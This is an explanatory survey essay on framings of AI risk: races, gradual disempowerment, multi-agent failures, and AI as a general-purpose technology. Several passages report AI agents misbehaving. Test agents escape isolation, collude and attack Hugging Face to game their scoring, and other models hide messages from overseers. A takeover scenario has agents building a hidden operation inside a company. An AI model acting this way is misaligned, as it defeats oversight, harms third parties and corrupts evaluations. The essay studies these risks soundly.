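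These models assume the players calculate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development immediately brought faster progress and more money, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The data did not support the planned comparison between these risk levels, and participants' attitudes to risk did not explain their choices. The researchers attributed unsafe development to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and recommended policies that reduce competitive pressure.

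The experiment gives some support to the structural framing, since rivalry seems to have influenced people more than the size of the danger did. However, the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hit people who had no part in the race. The participants also faced no pressure from a board or an army.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put language models into a race of this kind and compared them with human players. In each round, a company earns 2.4 for unsafe development against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while safe development earns 1.0 and 0.6 respectively. From the fifth round on, the race has a one in five chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The models followed more extreme policies than people did. Researchers who substitute language models for human participants could therefore misjudge how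 often people would choose safe development.

### Slow routes to loss of control

A race can end in a single disaster, but incentives could also lead people to lose control slowly, with no clear moment when it happened. In his 2019 essay "What failure looks like", Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure than goals they care about. For example, a police force could use it to reduce reported crime without making anyone safer. In his scenario, companies and governments come to depend on such systems, and people gradually lose the ability to notice and correct what has gone wrong. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* traces this and other slow takeoff scenarios to competitive pressure. In the second half of Christiano's essay, AI systems that seek influence eventually stop cooperating, which is closer to a takeover.

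The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risks, which are abrupt and dire events such as a takeover, with accumulative ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes her accumulative scenario as a combination of manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, lost trust, economic instability and rights violations. None of these need be a catastrophe in itself, but together they wear down political and economic systems until society collapses irreversibly.

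*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which institutions keep working but no longer need people. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work and thought. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. A company needs employees and customers, so it has to offer people something they want.

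AI could remove this dependence one decision at a time. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI systems decide faster and more cheaply. Workers who expect machines to replace them may stop investing in skills, which makes machines still more attractive to employers. As wages shrink, people have less to spend and less influence on what the economy produces. They might live comfortably on shares or state payments while most economic activity has nothing to do with them. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable.

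A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or heed their votes, especially if AI has also replaced the soldiers and police who could refuse its orders. AI could also make it easier for harmful ideologies to spread. An ideology that made its followers poor or got them killed used to have trouble spreading because it relied on living followers, but AI could do their work instead.

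Kulveit et al. also explain why one institution may not be able to rescue another. Suppose a government responds to unemployment by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. The payments would support people but leave them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. The companies could also use their growing wealth to influence that state. All this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked and no human plotted to seize power.

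They support the political part of the argument with rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens, the units of text that language models process, uses the same comparison to argue for passing the tax before governments lose their reason to care about their citizens. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. But Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose governments distribute a lot of oil money. They are better evidence that people can lose political influence while living comfortably.

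*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loss would be permanent only if people had neither influence over the direction of civilisation nor any realistic means of getting it back. Dependence on AI would not be enough, since a country that let AI run its tax office could still have officials who know how to take over again. Researchers therefore have reason to study whether human skills, rival institutions and the right to switch providers survive, separately from how many decisions AI makes.

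Studies of ordinary use could provide early evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in how people use language models. It connects these patterns to the larger argument through competition: if people working with AI produce work that does not reflect their values, but do so more efficiently than people working alone, their work could displace work done without AI. The study treats the disempowerment described by Kulveit's team as more permanent and pervasive than disempowerment in any single situation.

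### Disputes about gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, lead author of the report on AI-enabled coups, replied in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he called rough notes after a couple of days' reading. He agreed that most people could lose their power in this way but doubted that everyone would. He argued that if human labour became worthless, income would go to the owners of capital, who would be people. The few dozen leaders of dominant states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guessed that all humans losing power despite aligned AI was a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

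His objection assumes that owners and officials keep real control of what they nominally control. Shares protect people only as long as a state enforces property rights, and formal authority can outlast power. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king does not decide the rates or how to spend the money. The comparison is limited, because English kings lost their powers through civil war and revolution and knew they were losing them. Leaders who saw AI systems taking over their decisions might also fight back.

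Davidson also made the strongest case he could for the other side. He imagined about 20 frontier developers in several rival blocs and hundreds of firms that adapt their models for customers. The models are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. Customers prefer models that flatter them and play down distant dangers, so sellers stop investing in truthfulness. People who object use AI less and found fewer companies, and their share of the economy shrinks. In this scenario, persuading a dozen leaders would not stop the process.

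The disagreement affects when researchers should start. Davidson thought that much of the work could wait because a gradual problem would leave time to understand it and better AI would help people respond. If Kulveit's team are right, the people and institutions that would have to respond will be losing influence during that time. The team admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process. That is a reason to start early on measurement at least, because governments need to detect the trend before they can respond to it.

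Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team both describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, with feedback effects that only make the danger worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and countermovements, and fight over it, perhaps long before the most capable systems arrive. He uses the term "social singularity" for such an upheaval brought on by the expectation of advanced AI. Beliefs about AI could change events much as they do in a bank run, where customers can ruin a sound bank by believing that it will fail.

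Kulveit's team considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered that companies would use their wealth to weaken the opposition. The dispute is therefore about whether public resistance would be stronger than the companies' efforts to weaken it. People have successfully resisted new technologies many times, but workers who resisted could usually withhold labour that someone needed. If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but that doesn't make a good outcome more likely, because a violent conflict over AI could do lasting damage or push governments to automate their armies sooner.

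*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 forum post, argues that Kulveit's team overestimate today's institutions by describing them as fairly well aligned with human interests. If voters and consumers already have trouble correcting institutions, people have less influence to lose but also weaker means of stopping its decline.

### Who can change the incentives

In the structural framing, the important actors are those who can change the payoffs for many developers at once, such as states, regulators, technical standards bodies, and investors. In the two-developer example, a regulator that fined a developer 20 for haste would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did, because haste never gains a developer more than 19.5 over caution. A fine of 15 would work only if each developer expected the other to be cautious.

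The fine also has to apply to both developers, and the regulator must be able to tell haste from caution. Standard setters can help by defining what counts as adequate testing. Investors affect the size of the prize and the penalty for coming second, as Uber's engineers knew when they worried that the company might close their unit. Regulators are not always in the stronger position. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recall that when Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine before the parties reached an agreement.

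Rival states have no common regulator. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said he expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. If other governments think the same way, each one's restraint depends on what it believes about the others. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that a shared rule would require agreement on the problem and on where to set limits, the technical means to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations. They cite the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, as evidence that rivals can meet these conditions, at least for a while.

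Researchers who accept this framing study several parts of the problem:

- **Incentives:** how much of a lead developers gain by cutting corners, and which penalties, liability rules or agreements would change their choices.
- **Verification:** how an inspector could confirm that a company or state is keeping a promise without learning its other secrets.
- **Strategic stability:** whether AI can really locate hidden nuclear forces, and how governments could reassure one another if it can.
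- **Institutions:** which regulators and treaties have survived strong pressure to cheat, and how people can keep influence over institutions that no longer need their labour.

Kulveit and colleagues propose new statistics, such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the share of popular culture still created by people. They also want research on limiting AI's influence, strengthening human control, and aligning whole societies instead of single models.

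### Whether "structural" covers everything

Almost every harm has an incentive behind it, so a critic can object that the word "structural" excludes nothing. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Sam Clarke and Whittlestone, replies that the structural view is a lens, and a lens has no share of the total risk to count. The race example shows why. When both developers are hasty, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Removing the incentive for haste lowers it to 5%, a reduction of 15 points. Keeping the incentive but making hasty systems as safe as cautious ones also lowers it by 15 points. If these reductions were shares of the risk, they would add up to 30 points, which is more than the total risk of 20.

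A funder who accepts this answer cannot budget for structural risk in proportion to its size, but can still compare a better inspection method with a better alignment technique. Clarke and Whittlestone also allow for a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as anyone using it admits that its boundary is vague. They say their lens is essentially the same idea as Andrew Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, which lead to similar outcomes whoever takes part.

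David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and wrote *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. He objects mainly to the terms "accident", which makes a foreseeable danger sound unpredictable, and "misuse", which suggests a villain who wants to destroy the world. He thinks most of those responsible would be ordinary, somewhat selfish people who accept a small chance of disaster in return for a large personal benefit.

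Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that people still need a way to distinguish an AI that does what its designers wanted from one that does something they never wanted, because newcomers often assume that someone must have planned any AI catastrophe. Rohin Shah thought "structural" was more likely to excuse people, since it suggests that nobody in particular did anything wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point about rhetoric but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful. Both criticisms are partly right in the race example. Each developer knows the odds and chooses to rush, so each deserves blame, but blaming them will not change the incentives their successors face.

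In a later comment on his own post, Clarke wrote that the concept mostly added confusing abstraction. He said the important point was simply that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often because of all three.

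## The ecological framing: many AI systems interact

In the race between two developers, people decided how fast to go. As companies hand more work to AI agents, the agents will make more such decisions themselves, often in response to other agents. People who hold the ecological framing want to study these agents as a group, because a group can cause harm that nobody would predict from testing each agent alone.

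*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a low-stakes example in which an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, then cancel the rest once its user has chosen. One assistant doing this is a nuisance. If everyone's assistant does it, every restaurant looks full while many tables stay empty, even though each assistant has served its user well.

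### From copied workers to a production web

The economist Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a society of "ems", emulations of human brains that run on computers. Because anyone with the hardware can copy a skilled em, ems compete with their own copies for work, and their wages fall towards the cost of running them. Ordinary humans can no longer earn a living from their labour, even though no single em rules the world.

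In *Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each limited to certain tasks, than from one all-purpose agent (summarized in *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). A service might only design a circuit or check a contract, so it needn't be an artificial person with its own interests, as an em is. If Drexler is right, much of the danger depends on how people connect the services.

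Andrew Critch turned the idea into a story of human extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means a world with several AI-enabled powers instead of one. In his story, technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that adopt it make decisions faster, and the rest fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, and this "production web" can eventually operate without outside suppliers. The companies replace nearly all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

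For a long time, people benefit from the many cheap goods the companies sell. This also makes the companies hard to sue, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which humans need and machines do not.

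The story resembles gradual disempowerment, but it depends more on the machines' objectives. Critch describes each company as roughly maximising production, though its real objectives came from training and are opaque. A sceptic can therefore reply that the companies' software was misaligned from the start and that better alignment would have let the boards control their companies. The story shows how competition could spread and protect misaligned systems, but it is weaker evidence that interaction alone would cause extinction if every system did what its owners wanted.

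### Why stopping one company may not help

Critch tells the story three times. In the second version, software replaces engineers before managers, and in the third, the banks automate instead of losing their customers. All three versions end the same way because competitive pressure to produce favors whoever automates next. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues after a disturbance and that different agents can carry out the same step.

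His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, so removing the leader doesn't change the destination. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to split off.

As an invented example, suppose automated companies grow by 10% a year and companies run by people grow by 2%. If companies that refuse to automate start with half the economy, their share falls to 18% after 20 years and to about 2% after 50. Persuading one more company to refuse would barely change this, but a rule that removed the difference in growth rates would keep the share at 50%.

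Such a rule has to cover most competitors. In the third version, some countries relax regulations to attract automated companies, and stricter countries must follow or lose economic importance. Critch recommends work on both the agents and the process. Developers could give each system strong preferences against pushing humans aside, while governments and companies reduce competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways to deal with one another. He admits that nobody has yet worked out how much competitive pressure would be tolerable in a given industry.

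### Three ways groups of agents fail

In their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system. They sort failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though they could all have gained by it. In collusion, agents cooperate when people don't want them to, as when competitors fix prices.

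The report's own experiment on miscoordination used language models as drivers that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. The researchers trained one model to pull over to the right, following American rules, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian rules. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specially trained pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). Both models in the trained pair had the goal of letting the vehicle through, and each followed a rule that works when every driver follows it.

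The researchers built the incompatibility into the test, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often real cars would block an ambulance. They expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and predicting one another. It may persist where agents must decide quickly or keep information private.

**Conflict.** In the GovSim benchmark, Piatti and colleagues gave groups of agents a shared resource, such as a lake with a limited stock of fish. Each agent gains by catching more, but if they all take too much, the fish die out. Across three such situations and 15 language models, even the best performers preserved the resource in only 54% of runs. Rivera and colleagues put agents in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts to some degree, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available.

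Some evidence of collusion between algorithms comes from German petrol stations, which began in 2017 to adopt software that adjusted prices using data on competitors, past prices and the weather. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised the margin above wholesale prices by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. But the software wasn't randomly assigned to stations, so other explanations are harder to rule out than in an experiment.

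Motwani and colleagues tested whether language models could communicate secretly. One model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-2 could not do this. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time and GPT-4 26%, though nobody had trained them for it. This matters beyond markets because several proposals for controlling advanced AI use one model to check another, and the checks fail if the two models cooperate against their human overseers.

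All these language models are now old, so there is reason to expect that current models coordinate better. They won't necessarily show less conflict or collusion, because an agent that pursues its own interests may get better at exploiting others as it becomes more capable. The results on hidden messages are consistent with this concern, although four models are too few to establish a trend.

### What makes the failures more likely

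Hammond and colleagues identify seven risk factors, which are mechanisms that can produce any of these failures largely regardless of the agents' goals. They do not claim that the categories, which overlap, are complete.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A buyer's agent rejects a sound used car because it can't trust the seller |
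| Network effects | Small changes to agents or their connections alter the whole group | Errors build up as a news story passes from model to model |
| Selection pressures | Training and customers' choices favour certain behaviour | Agents that exploit others do well, and later agents inherit their strategies |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops | In 2011 two pricing bots on Amazon each asked $24 million for a biology textbook |
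| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't withdraw mistaken threats | An automated deterrent retaliates after a false alarm |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that its members lack | Models that are safe separately get round safeguards together |
| Multi-agent security | Contact between agents gives attackers new openings | One malicious image affects agent after agent |

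The experiment on news stories shows how an acceptable error can become a serious one. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite 100 articles repeatedly in different styles, then tested how well it could answer factual questions from each version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was about 6% per rewrite, which a publisher who tested only one rewrite might well have accepted.

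Failures can also spread quickly between AI systems. Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million connected agents and found that one adversarial image could compromise all of them in a number of steps that grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for example, it would take about 20 steps to reach a million. Safety engineers who wait for the first visible damage may have very little time to respond.

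In an experiment on selection pressures, Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a repeated cooperation game over several generations, in which later agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. GPT-4 groups began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. Researchers would need to observe groups over time to discover this difference, but the best remedy might be to choose or train a different model. The ecological framing can therefore lead researchers back to work on individual systems.

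### General intelligence as a patchwork

The production web consists of companies that are already highly capable. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider where such capability might first appear. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to perform any task that humans routinely perform, and think it may first emerge in a network of less capable agents with complementary skills. They call this patchwork AGI. Most safety methods assume instead that a developer will build AGI as one system and can test it before release.

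For example, four agents could together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One divides up the work and later combines the results, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. A large enough network of agents might do most human tasks this way, perhaps with people doing a few narrow jobs for it.

The case for expecting a patchwork of AI systems is mainly economic. The best general model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper specialised models where those are good enough. Standard protocols make it easier for agents to find one another and delegate work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if connecting agents becomes almost free, the network could grow faster than the means to supervise it. It might reach general intelligence unnoticed, because there would be no single system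 to test. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems beyond any member's ability, and for tightly connected clusters that persist over time.

The paper also supports its case with a now outdated measurement of individual agents' limits, which put most models' time horizon on software tasks below three hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and considered its tests unreliable beyond that length. Longer horizons make it more plausible that one system will become general by itself. The argument from cost still stands, but it better explains why people would use many agents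 than why general intelligence would first appear in a group.

Tomašev's team propose four layers of defence:

1. **Market design** sets the rules under which agents trade. Agents operate in an enclosed market whose connections to the internet, banks and infrastructure have controlled gates. They might have to deposit money that they lose if they act maliciously, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity looked dangerous.
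2. **Baseline agent safety** sets conditions for entry. Each agent must be aligned, resist manipulation, stop when an authorised person tells it to, and run inside its own sandbox, a restricted computing environment.
3. **Monitoring and oversight** looks for problems that the rules missed. Trained human overseers track signs of risk across the whole market and have the authority to intervene.
4. **Regulation** provides outside authority through liability law, safety standards, insurance and international coordination, along with measures against agents that accumulate too much computing power.

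Fees could make agents pay for the harm they cause others. In one of the paper's examples, an agent fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant, which slows every other agent's searches. The database would charge this agent a high fee but charge little for new, verifiable information.

The layers offer strong protection only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the four layers misses a tenth of dangerous events. If their failures are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four, but if they all miss the same events, one in ten does. The layers could well share weaknesses, because many agents, and the AI systems that judge them, may derive from the same few models.

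A market of agents is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but every useful connection through the enclosure is also a possible escape route. People could approve important actions, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a highly capable group of agents might manipulate the reviewers or overwhelm them with requests. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so owners may prefer a market without such checks. The researchers propose giving certified agents a price advantage, but admit that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

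### The attack on Hugging Face

One such enclosure failed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

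Many of these agents had impossible tasks, though OpenAI had not intended this. They looked for ways to get a passing mark anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they thought it would help the group.

The group reached goals that METR thinks similar agents probably could not have reached alone, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would be useful to others. The agents divided up work and developed rules for managing shared resources, though they also duplicated effort and sometimes came into conflict. METR cautions that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

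The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential information from the report. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they say the agents were often unreliable. The report's broad account is more reliable than any exact percentage in it.

The incident supports part of the ecological framing. A test of one isolated agent would not have revealed the division of labour, the sacrifices or how quickly one agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did. The agents' roles also shifted, much as roles do in Critch's walking group. The agent that started the main message board passed its work to a successor, which at first gave out about a fifth of all assignments. By the time of the attack, the successor's share had fallen to about a twentieth as other coordinators became more active.

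But the group was much less diverse than the populations Hanson, Drexler and Critch had in mind. OpenAI built and ran all the agents, which had no competing owners and nothing to sell one another. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that one internal model was primarily responsible for the activity and that another, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of it. The agents' similarity may have made cooperation easier, since *Distributional AGI Safety* had suggested that copies of one model would have fewer conflicting aims.

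One company could also stop the process, whereas no company in the production web could switch off all its competitors. Many of the agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, and the attack quickly lost momentum. The investigators don't know why so many runs ended at once. OpenAI's planned remedies were also within its own control. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* lists tighter limits on internet access, better isolation, closer monitoring of the models' reasoning and a faster response to alarms.

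Better alignment of the individual model might also have prevented the attack. The agents knew they were exceeding their task, so a model that reliably refused to do so would not have produced 700 attackers. In the restaurant example, by contrast, every assistant does what its user wants, but the group still causes harm.

The same events can also support a fear of takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, describes "a whole ecosystem" of agents that helped their peers and did not free-ride on others' work. Writing in a personal capacity, she expects that within six months frontier agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. The group could then bring in newer models, weaken the company's security and gradually gain control of its research, while governments and armies come to depend on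 the company's systems. A population of agents would then hold the decisive strategic advantage.

The attack is therefore strong evidence that developers should test groups of agents, even when all the agents are copies of one model. It is much weaker evidence about how agents with different owners would behave in a market, or whether regulators could control them.

### Who sets the rules, and what they need to know

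The ecological framing considers several actors besides frontier developers. Deployers decide how many agents to use, what the agents may do and when a person must approve an action. Platforms decide which agents can interact. Protocol designers decide what agents can learn about one another before they cooperate, through standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. Market regulators already deal with price-fixing and sudden crashes, but laws written for people may not cover software that learns to keep prices high without any intention to collude.

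Platforms with agents from many owners may already be large. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, had more than 770,000 registered agents, about 90,000 of them active over three weeks. These figures should be treated with caution because they are second-hand and the working paper promotes a system with its own crypto token. If they are roughly right, such a platform would be a better place than OpenAI's test environment to study how independently owned agents interact.

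**Multi-agent testing.** Hammond and colleagues want tests of whether groups of AI systems can manipulate people, collude or defeat safeguards that work against a single model. Simulations could cover larger populations, but researchers would have to check that they match real deployments, and the most advanced models may be too expensive to run in large numbers. Some tests use live systems. Ruan describes a 2026 study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which 20 researchers attacked agents for two weeks and produced 16 case studies of how the agents failed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 fund could pay for more tests of this kind.

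**Cooperation.** Agents with different owners need ways to share resources, settle disputes and keep promises. Researchers have taught simple agents to reward one another for cooperating, but as of early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no real transfer of these methods to agents based on language models. Software may have advantages that people lack. For example, one agent might prove that it will keep a promise by letting another inspect its code. Inspecting code could also make threats more believable, so better commitment tools will not always lead to more peaceful outcomes.

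**Collusion.** Work on collusion can conflict with work on cooperation, because agents that trust each other and communicate well can also cheat a third party more easily. Researchers have tried to obstruct price-fixing by making sellers choose from a coarser set of prices. They have also proposed rewording messages between models to destroy hidden content while keeping the meaning, though results on watermarking, a related technique, suggest that some hidden signals would survive.

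*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) builds on Google DeepMind's proposal with a "governance graph" that specifies who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized and how the system records evidence. The aim is to make collusion unprofitable, so that obeying the rules is each agent's best choice even if it has hidden goals. That depends on detecting violations often enough. If an agent gains 10 by colluding, is caught a quarter of the time and keeps its gain when caught, the penalty must be above 40 for it to lose on average. If better hidden messages reduce detection to one time in 20, the penalty must be above 200.

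**Agent identity.** Penalties also require knowing which agent acted and who owns it. Tomašev and colleagues would give each agent an unforgeable digital identifier tied to its owner's legal identity, and would extend this to any agents it helps create. Without such a rule, an owner could abandon an agent with a bad reputation and start a new copy. Identifiers would have added little to the response at Hugging Face once investigators knew that OpenAI ran all the attackers. They would matter much more in an attack by agents from hundreds of owners, some of whom might not know their agents had taken part.

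## The general-purpose-technology framing: AI transforms society through use

AI could transform society as electricity did, through the many uses people find for it, even without AI agents. The general-purpose-technology framing therefore gives most weight to who uses AI, what they use it for, and how they reorganise their work and institutions around it. The ecological framing is concerned instead with how AI agents affect one another and the people around them.

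The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Such a technology has uses in many industries, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity qualifies because it powered both factories and homes, its generators and motors improved for decades, and inventors used it to make refrigerators and radios. A vaccine does not qualify, even if it saves millions of lives, because it has only one use.

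Dafoe's handbook chapter lists printing, steam engines, railways and computers as further examples of general-purpose technologies, and suggests that AI may become the clearest example. It also notes that early versions of such technologies often looked harmless and not very useful. The first computers were huge and hard to program, and few people who saw one could have predicted how later versions would change offices, banks or armies.

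### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years afterwards. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor retell this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which has done the most to popularise this framing.

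A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came only when owners redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which they could do once each machine had its own motor. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy, so owners also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so firms in each industry had to find it by experiment.

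Even people who accept the comparison disagree about how far AI will repeat this pattern. Dafoe expects AI to transform politics and the economy faster than most earlier general-purpose technologies did, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades.

### How mundane AI could make a catastrophe more likely

Dafoe's version of the framing draws on his colleague Ben Garfinkel's overview of general-purpose technologies. Dafoe starts from AI that is useful but unremarkable and asks what happens when everyone has it. Over the past two centuries, technological change has on balance been good for workers and liberal institutions. Much like Kulveit's team, Dafoe suspects this was because economies and armies needed ordinary people. If that need disappeared, labour's share of income could fall, reducing the relative equality that supports democracy.

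A dictator who uses AI for surveillance, better lie detection and autonomous weapons could survive opposition that would have brought down earlier regimes. AI could also concentrate markets, so that a few companies win most of the world's customers and gain political influence as well as revenue.

AI could make war more likely by changing the balance of power. A state that expects a rival to overtake it may prefer to fight now, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. Dafoe's earlier essay also cites his work with Garfinkel on the balance between attack and defence. When attacking becomes easier, a government has more to gain from starting a war and more reason to fear that others will. AI that exposed hidden nuclear forces would be an extreme case of this.

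Dafoe counts most of these changes as risk factors, because unequal, distrustful or warring societies are worse at handling other dangers, including more advanced AI. For example, democracies are less likely to regulate frontier developers well if social media and automated propaganda leave them unable to agree on basic facts. People may also react before the changes arrive. Workers and firms that expect to lose from a new technology have resisted it by means ranging from lobbying for minor protections to revolution.

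Dafoe asks readers to treat these claims as hypotheses. That caution is needed because the same technology can have opposite effects. Cheap analysis of satellite images helps a government find its enemy's missiles, but it also helps inspectors verify a treaty. A researcher who wants to prioritize one of these risk factors first has to show that AI makes it worse overall.

### AI as normal technology

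Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread and cause harm in the ways other powerful technologies have, and think it should be governed accordingly. Their main claim is that many steps lie between a new AI capability and its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many of them.

The essay separates AI methods, applications and adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor split adoption further, because learning to use a product is different from changing an organisation or a law to suit it. The table combines their account with examples from Narayanan's slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

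| Stage | Example | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | A large language model | Hardware, cost, and researchers' attachment to popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Unreliability, unwritten knowledge, and the cost of real-world mistakes | Trials with professionals |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Habits and the time it takes to learn | Hours of use, and for which tasks |
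| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and the need for collective action | Productivity and jobs |

Progress can be fast at one stage and very slow at the next. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and data from that driving improved the software. This process took more than two decades because mistakes made while learning on public roads can kill people.

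A tool the company Epic sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution can be justified. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One reason was that the model had learned from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted the illness.

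Narayanan and Kapoor also surveyed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimates of criminal or insurance risk. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute much of this delay to safety. But simple methods can also be cheaper and almost as accurate when there is little data, so the survey is stronger evidence of slow adoption than of safety as its cause. The number of users, by contrast, can overstate how much a technology is used. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

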